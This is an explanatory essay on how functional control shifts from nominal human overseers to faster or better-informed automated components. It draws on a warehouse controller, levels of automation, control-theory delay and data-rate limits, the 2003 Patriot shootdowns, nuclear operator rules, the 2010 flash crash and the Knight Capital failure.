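# Formal authority and functional control in automated systems: who decides in practice

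## The right to decide and the power to determine what happens

In many automated systems, one party has the right to decide and another determines what happens. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or reverse a decision, and it comes from law, contract, rank or procedure. Functional control is the power to determine what happens in practice. Economists, who study the same gap inside firms, call it real authority. The same party often has both, but when they are separated, a person may hold the title and be blamed for results that a program or a faulty sensor produced. One view, which dates back at least to 1960, is that functional control then goes to whichever part of the system acts fastest and brings together the most information.

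In a frozen-food warehouse, for example, a manager sets the policy that the stock stays at −18 °C or colder and that the plant buys as little electricity as it can during the expensive evening hours. An operator on shift turns that policy into a set-point, the target value that a slower level gives to a faster controller, and watches the plant on a screen. The controller is a small computer that compares the air temperature with the set-point every few seconds and switches the compressors on or off.

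The manager decides how cold the store should be. The operator decides what target to enter tonight, and whether to shut a compressor down for repair. The controller has no formal authority, but its program and a thermometer, rather than either person, determine whether the third compressor runs at 3:14 in the morning. Both people have the authority to change that outcome. The manager may overrule the operator, and the operator may override the controller, which means cancelling or replacing what the machine is doing. The operator is the overseer, the person who holds formal authority over an automated component while it runs. A component is anything in the system that can affect the outcome, such as a person, a program, a device or an organisation.

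As a working test, a component has functional control over an outcome if the outcome would have changed had the component chosen differently, and nobody else would have corrected that choice in time. For a device, "choice" means only the output it produces from its inputs. "In time" means before the commit point, the moment after which an action can no longer be stopped or easily undone.

Suppose a software fault leaves the compressors off from midnight. The controller passes the test for control over whether they run during the next ten seconds, since nobody would step in that quickly. But a well-insulated store takes many hours to warm, and the commit point for the stock comes only when the ice cream has softened, because refreezing will not make it saleable again. An operator who sees the temperature climbing at one o'clock has most of the night to start the compressors by hand. The operator,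 not the controller, therefore has functional control over whether the stock spoils, even on the many nights when the operator does nothing.

Suppose instead that the thermometer sticks at −20 °C. The controller leaves the compressors off because the reading is cold enough. The operator's screen shows the same reading, so the operator will do nothing, despite having the right to intervene, a working switch and several hours to act. The test must therefore count a choice only if the component had time to make it and some information that could have led to it. Otherwise, a blindfolded person with a hand on the stop switch would pass the test.

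The test depends on what others *would* have done, which is harder to establish than what they could have done, and an accident record is not always enough to establish it. The test also does not always identify a single party as having control. If the manager had chosen −10 °C as the policy, the store would have been warmer all year and nobody would have corrected it, so the manager has functional control over the store's usual temperature, while the controller has it over the next ten seconds. The test also gives only a yes or no answer, not a degree of control as a numerical measure would.

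### Ability and responsibility

People often run two neighbouring notions together with these. Ability is having what it takes to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out, and it includes tools and time as well as skill. Responsibility is the duty to see that something goes well and the liability to answer for it afterwards. The engineer Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed in 2012 a rule that ties both to authority:

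ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

The signs rank shares in a task and are not arithmetic. People should answer only for what they have the right to control, and should have the right to control only what they are able to control. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), a paper on how people can stay in control of AI systems and so answerable for them, applies this rule to those systems and adds that only humans can bear responsibility. Some engineer, manager or user must therefore be responsible for whatever a machine is able or allowed to do.

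People can lose the ability to control an automated system while keeping formal authority over it. A driver with final authority over a fully autonomous car may lose track of the road, or lose driving skill through lack of practice. If the car alerts the driver only at the last second, the driver may also have too little time to act. In hiring, a manager with the last word on candidates may approve whatever an AI system recommends. This is called rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal without information or time that could have led to a refusal.

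Designers sometimes knowingly break the rule that authority should not exceed ability. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, the car could take over and brake in an emergency that left the driver too little time to react. The driver still had the right to override the car at that moment, because liability law and regulation at the time required that drivers always have that right.

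The rule is advice about how to build a system, and knowing that a system follows it is not enough to work out who determines a given outcome. For example, an experienced operator may be able to run the warehouse by hand but leave everything to the controller for years. The rule does help diagnose an unfair arrangement. On the night of the stuck thermometer, the operator had full authority and, very likely, full responsibility under the contract, but had no ability to notice the fault.

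### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

Engineers call the operator's job supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) described it as an arrangement in which people set the starting conditions for a computer, monitor it and adjust it now and then, while the computer closes the control loop by reading the sensors, driving the machinery and reading the sensors again. They aptly wrote of a person who "nominally directs and oversees" the process.

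An experimental manipulator arm, used in research on undersea work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1970s, illustrates how an operator and a computer can divide control. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut, recorded the position and entered a short program. The arm would grip the nut, turn it half a circle and pull. If the pull met more than a certain force, the nut was still on the thread, and the arm would let go and start again. Once the operator pressed a button to start the program, the computer determined when the nut was free, using a threshold the operator had chosen beforehand.

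Sheridan and Hennessy also allowed a broader definition, which covers a computer that combines and transforms data for display and works out detailed actions from an operator's general commands. Under that definition, the computer can mediate both the operator's commands to the machinery and what the operator sees of it. An operator overseeing such a system then depends on it for evidence of its own faults.

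*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a scale of ten levels of automation to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is automated. In the version engineers usually quote, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person afterwards only if asked, and at level 9 only if its own program calls for it. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

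*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies such a scale separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital or a bank can automate the first two almost completely and leave the choice of action to a person. The scale for decisions would then show a human in control, even though everything that person knows about the case has come through the machine.

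A level of automation mostly describes what a machine has permission to do. Miller (2005) made this point in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* about the original ten levels, which describe the relationship between person and machine but not what either is doing. Miller compared automation to a subordinate who arranges a business trip. The subordinate gains autonomy by receiving a broader task ("get me there on Monday" instead of a list of bookings), by no longer having to ask for approval, or by being allowed to spend $5,000 instead of $100. Miller called these three separate dimensions abstraction, authority and aggregation, where aggregation means the resources at the subordinate's disposal. A program with very little formal authority may therefore have a broad task and a large budget.

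Miller divided the authority dimension into seven grades, from full delegation to none. Under "approval", the subordinate must submit a plan and wait. Under "override", the subordinate may proceed until the supervisor steps in. Miller warned that the supervisor may not be able to step in soon enough, and that a late intervention may itself destabilise the system. If a system allows two seconds for a veto but the person needs ten to understand the screen, the system is at level 6 by its specification and somewhere above level 7 by the working test.

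### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and regulators often reduce all these levels to two phrases. A person is "in the loop" when the machine waits for their approval before it acts, as at level 5, and "on the loop" when the machine acts unless they stop it, as at level 6. If the overseer falls asleep, a level 5 machine does not act, but a level 6 machine does.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the word "loop". They trace the image to robotics and to an early drawing by Sheridan and co-workers, in which a circuit of sensor, controller and actuator is extended to pass through a person. Information travels one way around that circuit and instructions travel back, so the path returns to where it began. Systems that make decisions about people seldom have such a path. Data about a loan applicant, for example, come from many sources, and the decision is not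 routinely sent back to those sources.

Wilson and colleagues say that the phrase "human in the loop" mixes two meanings. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act, while a control loop issues instructions by default. A company can therefore advertise a human in the loop when that person only receives copies. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, on the model of greenwashing, and would rather ask what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention changes anything. They grant that a real loop exists where people's feedback continues to train a model, but that loop is meant for learning rather than oversight.

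The criticism of the loop metaphor is right, and the missing return path has practical consequences. A loan officer who confirms a machine's refusals never finds out which of the applicants would have repaid, and so has little chance of learning when to disagree. The distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop" is still useful, with or without feedback, because it specifies what happens when the person does nothing. A system with a person in the loop does not act until that person approves, while a system with a person on the loop acts unless that person intervenes, but neither term is evidence that the person has functional control.

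### Speed and information as separate claims

Well before the levels of automation were proposed, Norbert Wiener warned that control could slip from people to machines. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gives two reasons for the worry. One is that people act slowly, so "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". By the time a driver has reacted and stopped the car, it may already have hit the wall.

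Wiener's other reason was that we may lack information. Even if we could change the machine's course, he argued, we may not know that we need to. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles can fall over because the body sends no signals about its own position. Wiener tended to join the two reasons, as when he observed that a machine may take in data faster than we can, so that we learn too late when to turn it off. In his own examples, however, speed is not the problem. A bottle factory with orders to maximise production bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener also supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have directed the actions of a duller Roman master, through cleverness rather than speed.

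So the proposition that control goes to the fastest and best-informed component contains two claims, and each needs its own test:

- **The speed claim:** functional control over an outcome goes to the component that acts fastest.
- **The information claim:** functional control over an outcome goes to the component that draws together the most information bearing on it.

Speed prevents correction because a decision becomes final before anyone else can act. Even with ample time, a monopoly of information can have the same effect, because nobody else knows of a reason to act.

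The speed claim and the information claim can also point to different components. For example, the warehouse might have a safety switch that shuts off a compressor within a fraction of a second when the pressure is too high, and the firm might then install a planning program that calculates new set-points once an hour from electricity prices, the weather forecast, the delivery schedule and every thermometer in the building. The speed claim points to the switch, which responds to a single number, while the information claim points to the planning program, which is thousands of times slower. Neither points to the manager, who is slower still and may know less than the operator or the program about the state of the plant on any given night, but who chose the −18 °C limit that the program's set-points may not exceed.

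## How speed shifts control

Whether a person can intervene in time depends on how long the intervention takes and how long remains before the commit point. The person has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and act, and then the action has to take effect. In the frozen-food warehouse, an operator might take two minutes to notice an alarm, five to find that the compressors have stopped, one to decide to start them by hand and three to reach the switch, and the air might need another twenty to cool. The total is 31 minutes, well under the hours the ice cream takes to soften.

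Nuclear regulators use much the same list. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method for estimating how often operators fail at a task (NRC, 2022) divides the human part of a response into detection, understanding, decision-making and execution, and adds coordination between teams. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), counts the plant's own response separately. If a cooling system needs ten minutes to make a reactor safe, an operator who starts it nine minutes before the limit is too late.

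### A race against the commit point

People's response times vary, so the comparison gives a probability. Suppose a person's response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 seconds. In that distribution, the chance of finishing in the next second is always the same, however long the person has already taken. If the machine commits after 5 seconds, then

P(person first) = 1 − e^(−5/30) ≈ 0.15

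The person acts before the machine in about 15% of cases. In the other 85%, the machine determines the outcome, even though the person has the right to veto every decision. For the person to act first 95% of the time, the machine would have to wait about 90 seconds, three times the person's mean response time.

The 15% figure is too high, because about a fifth of those successes come from responses of under one second, which is too little time to read a screen and think about it. If the person needs at least 2 seconds to respond and the mean stays at 30 seconds, the figure drops to about 10%. If the person needs at least 5 seconds, it drops to zero, and training that shortens the average response time but not the minimum will not raise it.

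Averages can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose the machine waits 40 seconds. A designer who compares 40 with the mean of 30 would conclude that the person has enough time, but under the same distribution the person is late in 26% of cases. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that single figures of this kind can hide the differences between crews and between conditions. The NRC method they build on therefore compares the whole distribution of the time required with the whole distribution of the time available. This gives Pt, the probability of being late. The NRC combines it with Pc, the probability that the person would fail even with adequate time:

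P(failure) = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

With a 0.26 probability of failing for lack of time (Pt) and a 0.05 probability of failing for other reasons (Pc), the person fails about 30% of the time. The claim about speed concerns only Pt, because unlimited time would reduce Pt to zero but the person would still fail in 5% of cases, for instance by misreading the situation.

### Errors that grow while the overseer waits

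The race has a single deadline. Many overseers have a different job, which is to keep correcting something that drifts, as a person does when balancing a broom on one palm. The further the broom leans, the faster it falls. Call the error x, and suppose it grows in proportion to its own size:

dx/dt = ax

The overseer pushes back with strength k, in proportion to a reading that is T seconds old:

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

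The strength k has to exceed a, or the error outgrows the correction. But a strong push based on an old reading overshoots. By the time it arrives, the broom may already be upright or leaning the other way, and the push then makes matters worse. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, worked out the longest delay that each strength can tolerate and showed that it is always shorter than 1/a. Whatever the strength, then, stability requires

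aT < 1

For an error that doubles every 10 seconds, a is about 0.069 per second and 1/a is 14.4 seconds. An overseer whose readings are 15 seconds old will lose control of the error, however strongly they correct it. The practical limit is shorter, because a delay close to 14.4 seconds is tolerable only when the correction barely outweighs the growth. At k = 2a, the longest tolerable delay is 8.7 seconds.

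This result assumes that the error grows at a constant rate and that the correction depends only on one old reading. An overseer with a good model of the system can do better by calculating the current error from the old reading and the corrections already sent. Kunisch and Rodrigues designed a controller that does this when the delay is known. However, any inaccuracy in the reading grows along with the error, and in the example it would grow fourfold over a 20-second delay.

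The limit applies only to errors that grow by themselves. If an error stays the same size, an overseer can correct it despite any fixed delay by making gentle enough corrections. Where the limit applies, it is a threshold. For the error that doubles every 10 seconds, a controller with readings a millisecond old and a person with readings three seconds old both meet it, so either can keep the system stable, though the controller may correct the error more tightly.

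### How many bits an overseer needs

A second result from control theory, the data-rate theorem, concerns the amount of information an overseer must receive in a given time. Suppose the system moves in steps. Each independent way in which an error can develop is a mode, and the size of a mode, |λ|, is the factor by which that error is multiplied at each step. A mode is unstable if this factor is above 1. To keep the system stable, the overseer must receive R bits per step, where

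R > Σ log₂|λ|, summed over the unstable modes

Suppose the overseer knows only that the error lies within an interval that doubles in width at every step. One bit per step, telling the overseer which half of the interval contains the error, cancels the doubling. Shrinking the interval takes more than one bit per step. A system with two unstable modes, whose errors grow by factors of 2 and 8 per step, needs more than 1 + 3 = 4 bits per step.

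*The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues, 2016) gives the required data rate in continuous time as a/ln 2 bits per second, or one bit each time the error doubles. Controlling an error that doubles every 10 seconds therefore requires only a tenth of a bit per second.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people typically process about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing and remembering. The survey counted only differences that change the result, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the figure is contested and gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading.

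At 10 bits per second, one person has a hundred times the capacity needed for the single error. If that person has to handle 1,000 separate errors of the same kind, the requirement rises to 100 bits per second, ten times the person's capacity. The delay limit for each error is still 14.4 seconds, and the person could perhaps respond to any one of them in three. The person fails because there are too many errors to attend to, so reacting faster to a single alarm would not help much.

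The theorem assumes a linear system and an error-free link, and only bits about the errors in question count toward the rate. It gives the minimum rate for stability, not for good performance. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) shows that random disturbances don't change this minimum but do affect the rate needed for a given level of performance. If the link is noisy, the overseer needs a stricter kind of reliability for every unstable mode, which *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* expresses as "anytime capacity".

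Timing can also carry information. Khojasteh and colleagues studied a sensor that sends a message only when the error reaches an agreed size, so the moment of sending reveals how large the error is. An operator who trusts an alarm likewise learns something from its silence. If the sensor's messages arrive instantly, any data rate above zero is enough to keep the system stable. The advantage shrinks as messages take longer to arrive. Once the delay exceeds the doubling time, 10 seconds in the example, the sensor has to send data faster than the theorem's minimum rate.

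### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the system, describes its two modes. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, where the system fires unless someone stops it. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode, but reversed that instruction in the Gulf War of the early 1990s because intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to approve each step.

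On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired. The target was a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, and both airmen died.

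The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board found many contributory factors, including the computer's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which covered types from all over the world and not just the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could reach headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed procedures and the rules of engagement.

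Commanders then tried to build in a pause by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the tactical director at battalion level gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor shot the plane down, killing the pilot.

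An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. He argued that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. In an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he counted 11 engagements by US units, two of them against friendly aircraft, and described a culture of "trusting the system without question".

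The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached a similar view. The Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the system engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The board called for more control by operators. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles did any damage. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, accepted that the speed and complexity of modern air defence leave no realistic alternative to automation.

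The Patriot cases support the speed claim only in part. A minute can be long enough to decide. In the race model, a person with a mean response time of 30 seconds would beat a 60-second deadline 86% of the time, and the Patriot crew in the Tornado case did decide before their deadline. But with a poor radio connection and a display that showed an incoming missile, they could not easily get evidence from outside the battery in that time. The computer had also created the deadline by labelling the Tornado a missile. The Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft, so if the computer had classified the Tornado as an aircraft, the crew would have had no attack to defend themselves against. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director had two decisions in mind, to get ready and then to fire. The automatic mode merged them into one and left only the option of aborting a missile already in flight.

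### Giving operators no credit for the first half hour

When nuclear engineers analyse how a plant would survive an accident, they assume that operators do nothing useful for the first minutes. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects this period to last about 30 minutes. Any fault that develops faster than that should trigger the safety systems automatically, and those systems must have enough capacity, such as enough cooling water, to cope without operators. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives example periods of 30 minutes before actions in the control room and 60 minutes before actions elsewhere in the plant.

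The operators may start a safety system before it starts automatically, or step in if it fails. But the design should prevent them from switching off a safety system that is responding correctly to a continuing demand. They have less formal authority in the first minutes than the Patriot crews, and the design does not depend on a quick decision from them.

People are too slow to handle the fastest faults, which is the usual explanation for automating the response, but ONR's 30-minute rule has more to do with mistakes. The rule assumes that operators are most likely to err just after an accident begins, when they face stress and a flood of alarms before they understand what has happened. ONR says the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The US regulator, the NRC, made a similar assumption in 1982, when it considered automating more of these tasks. Its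 *Item B-17* assumed failure rates of 1 in 100 for trained operators in the early period, 1 in 1,000 for the same operators later on, and 1 in 10,000 for automatic controls. These were rough inputs to a cost estimate, not measurements. The NRC closed the matter in 2000 without a new requirement, after concluding that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

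ONR allows exceptions where diagnosis takes almost no time. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already attending to the load, has few possible faults to consider, and would respond to any of them by stopping the crane. The plant's owner may reasonably claim that the driver will act in much less than 30 minutes. The time a person needs therefore depends partly on the task, and a designer can shorten it by making the fault obvious and the response simple.

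### When being slow costs nothing

Once the automatic systems have shut a reactor down and are cooling it, the plant is in the same condition whether an operator takes five minutes or 25 to understand the fault, and the next decision is still open. The automatic system acts much faster than the operator, but its speed keeps that decision available to a person and does not give the system control over what happens in the second half hour.

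Making an action reversible gives a reviewer more time to stop it, because it delays the point at which the action becomes final. Suppose a payment program sends a transfer after 5 seconds, and a reviewer takes 30 seconds on average to respond. If nobody can recall the money, the reviewer stops about 15% of the bad transfers that they would have refused. If the bank can recall it in full for an hour, the reviewer stops practically all of them, even though the program is just as fast. Recall only works this well if it also undoes the consequences of the action. In a market crash, for example, other traders react to a mistaken sale within moments, and cancelling the sale later does not undo what they did.

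Acting first therefore gives a component functional control only if its action is hard to reverse, or if an error would grow beyond correction before anyone else could respond. Otherwise, the action is provisional. Even when one of these conditions holds, a slower component may have set the limits within which the fast one acts, as the designers of a reactor's safety system do.

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli proposes building the condition into military AI systems. A machine could reposition itself or collect more sensor data on its own, since these actions are low-stakes and a commander can reverse them. Before a strike that risks irreversible harm, it would have to wait for a person's authorisation, and abort if none arrived in time. A commander who responded too slowly would lose an opportunity to strike but not control over whether the strike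 happens.

That works if doing nothing is safer than a mistaken attack. It may not be when a missile is incoming, because waiting also has a commit point, after which it is too late to intercept. After the F/A-18 incident, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley observed that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain that authorisation, so the order in effect removed the Patriot from combat. There were no further ballistic missiles to engage after the order.

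## Algorithmic trading: two failures and the limits they led to

On an electronic exchange, a trade reaches its commit point when a computer matches a buyer's order with a seller's. The trader may cancel the order until then, but an order at an attractive price can be matched within milliseconds. Investigators have reconstructed two trading failures in unusual detail: a crash across the US markets on 6 May 2010, and a software fault that cost the brokerage Knight Capital more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. In both cases people had many minutes to act, far longer than they had to stop any single trade.

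### From an instruction to a trade

Suppose a pension fund manager decides to sell a million shares. Offering them all at once would push the price down, so a trader gives the job to an execution algorithm, a program that splits the "parent" order into many small "child" orders and spreads them over time. The trader chooses its settings, such as the lowest acceptable price. Another program, the router, sends each child order to whichever exchange seems likely to have a buyer. The exchange's matching engine then pairs it with a buy order, usually taking the best price first and, among equal prices, the earliest order.

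A different party holds formal authority at each step. The fund manager has the right to decide whether to sell and how much, and the trader has the right to decide how. The broker, whose exchange connection carries the orders, may block any of them. The exchange may pause trading and, under its rules, cancel some trades afterwards. But normally none of them looks at a child order before it becomes a trade.

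### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the US stock market, investigated the crash jointly with staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes their joint report at length, and a summary in the trade publication FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, adds detail. All times below are Eastern.

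Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. By early afternoon, the buy orders waiting for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held. Its execution algorithm was programmed to target 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The sale took about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the company had made a trade at least as large partly by hand, and it had taken five hours.

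Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a 9% rule means selling 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000, the rule means selling 2,700, although no new buyers have arrived.

Something like this happened on 6 May. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and seldom hold much for long, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them as the price fell 3%. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7% in those seconds, and the waiting buy orders fell to $58 million.

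At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to prevent chains of stop orders. A stop order turns into a sale once the price falls to a chosen level, and that sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. The safeguard pauses trading if such a chain would move the price by more than a fixed amount, which at the time was 6 index points, or a little over half a percent. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. An auction then set a new starting price, and trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the drop. The fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, when the price was already rising.

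A second crisis began in individual shares as the E-mini's was ending. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically, and their staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could manage only a few securities, and others stopped bidding. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then returned to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the close but let many others at badly depressed prices stand.

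The E-mini pause was too short for much human thought. The people at the exchange who had earlier chosen its 6-point trigger and five-second length had the most influence on it. The fund company's traders had thirteen minutes between the start of their program and the pause, so the program's speed doesn't explain why they didn't cancel it. They could also have set a minimum price for it.

### The dispute over the cause

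The exchange's owner, CME Group, replied to the joint report on 1 October 2010. It called the sale legitimate and consistent with market practice, and said the seller had made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It also said the seller sold more than half of its contracts as the market rose. That agrees with the regulators' figures, in which the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the pause. CME Group had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly, but nobody seems to have disputed these numbers.

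A seller can account for a small share of trading but a large share of the imbalance between selling and buying. By the regulators' count, investors selling to reduce their holdings sold a net 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while investors buying to keep took only about 50,000. This one program sold 35,000, more than the entire 30,000 difference. Firms that trade in and out during the day would have had to absorb that difference, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on that day or the three before it.

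Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, with the account on each side. They classified 16 of the 15,422 accounts active on 6 May as high-frequency traders, and these 16 did almost 29% of the trading. During the crash they did not take on the excess contracts, and their holdings moved with the price in the same way as on the previous three days, whereas the pattern of slower intermediaries changed. On those earlier days, the 16 or so fast accounts made about 34% of all purchases at the current asking price, but about 58% of the last hundred just before the price went up. They were very good at trading just ahead of a price change, which is a narrower power than deciding where the market goes over ten minutes.

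In 2015 the US authorities put forward another cause of the crash, accusing Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of "spoofing", or placing orders he did not intend to fill, to mislead others about supply or demand. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined every order in the E-mini's book to the millisecond. They found that sell orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no relationship to later price movements, and thought the regulators' original explanation fitted the data. In November 2016 Sarao admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including 6 May, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), but his admission does not settle whether the imbalance caused the crash.

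Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a third paper titled *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence about arbitrageurs, traders who buy an asset where its price is lower and sell it where its price is higher. Their trades normally give a seller on one exchange access to buyers on all the others. If they stop trading, the seller has to rely on buyers on the same exchange. According to a summary of the study in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

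It is unclear whether the pause even helped. CME Group and the regulators credited it with giving buyers time to return. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a fund tracking the same index arrived with growing delays during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to mark these trades as late, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones, and they might have done so without the pause. Aldrich and colleagues called this explanation preliminary.

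It is therefore hard to apply the working test for functional control, which is to consider what would have happened if a component had chosen differently. On the regulators' account, a price limit on one program might have prevented the crash. If the market was already so fragile that another large order would have triggered the crash, the fund company controlled at most its timing.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

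Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC described Knight's failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code for its router so that its customers could take part. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

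The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders carrying that flag reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg ran and kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

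The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, nearly 19,000 trades per order. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed $3.15 billion of other shares, which it had sold without having.

No person could have vetted trades arriving at an average of 1,500 a second, but a person could have stopped the router. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. But the account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell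 where these came from.

The monitor they were watching, called PMON, was not connected to the part of the system that sent orders. It raised no alarms and did not display the limits it was meant to help people stay within, so the viewer had to know them already. It also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy. The account had a limit of $2 million, but reaching it did not block anything.

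Knight's staff then made matters worse. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and looked for the cause while the router was still trading. They reasonably suspected the newest change, but the fault was on the one server that had not received it. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. That left the old Power Peg function on those servers too, and further customer orders triggered it.

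The speed of trading explains why nobody stopped the individual trades, but it explains much less of the loss. If the pace was even, disconnecting the router after one minute would have limited Knight to roughly 90,000 trades instead of 4 million. Knight's staff had the authority and the time to do that, but they did not clearly understand what was happening and had no rule telling them to disconnect the router before looking for the cause.

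### Price spikes too quick for anyone to stop

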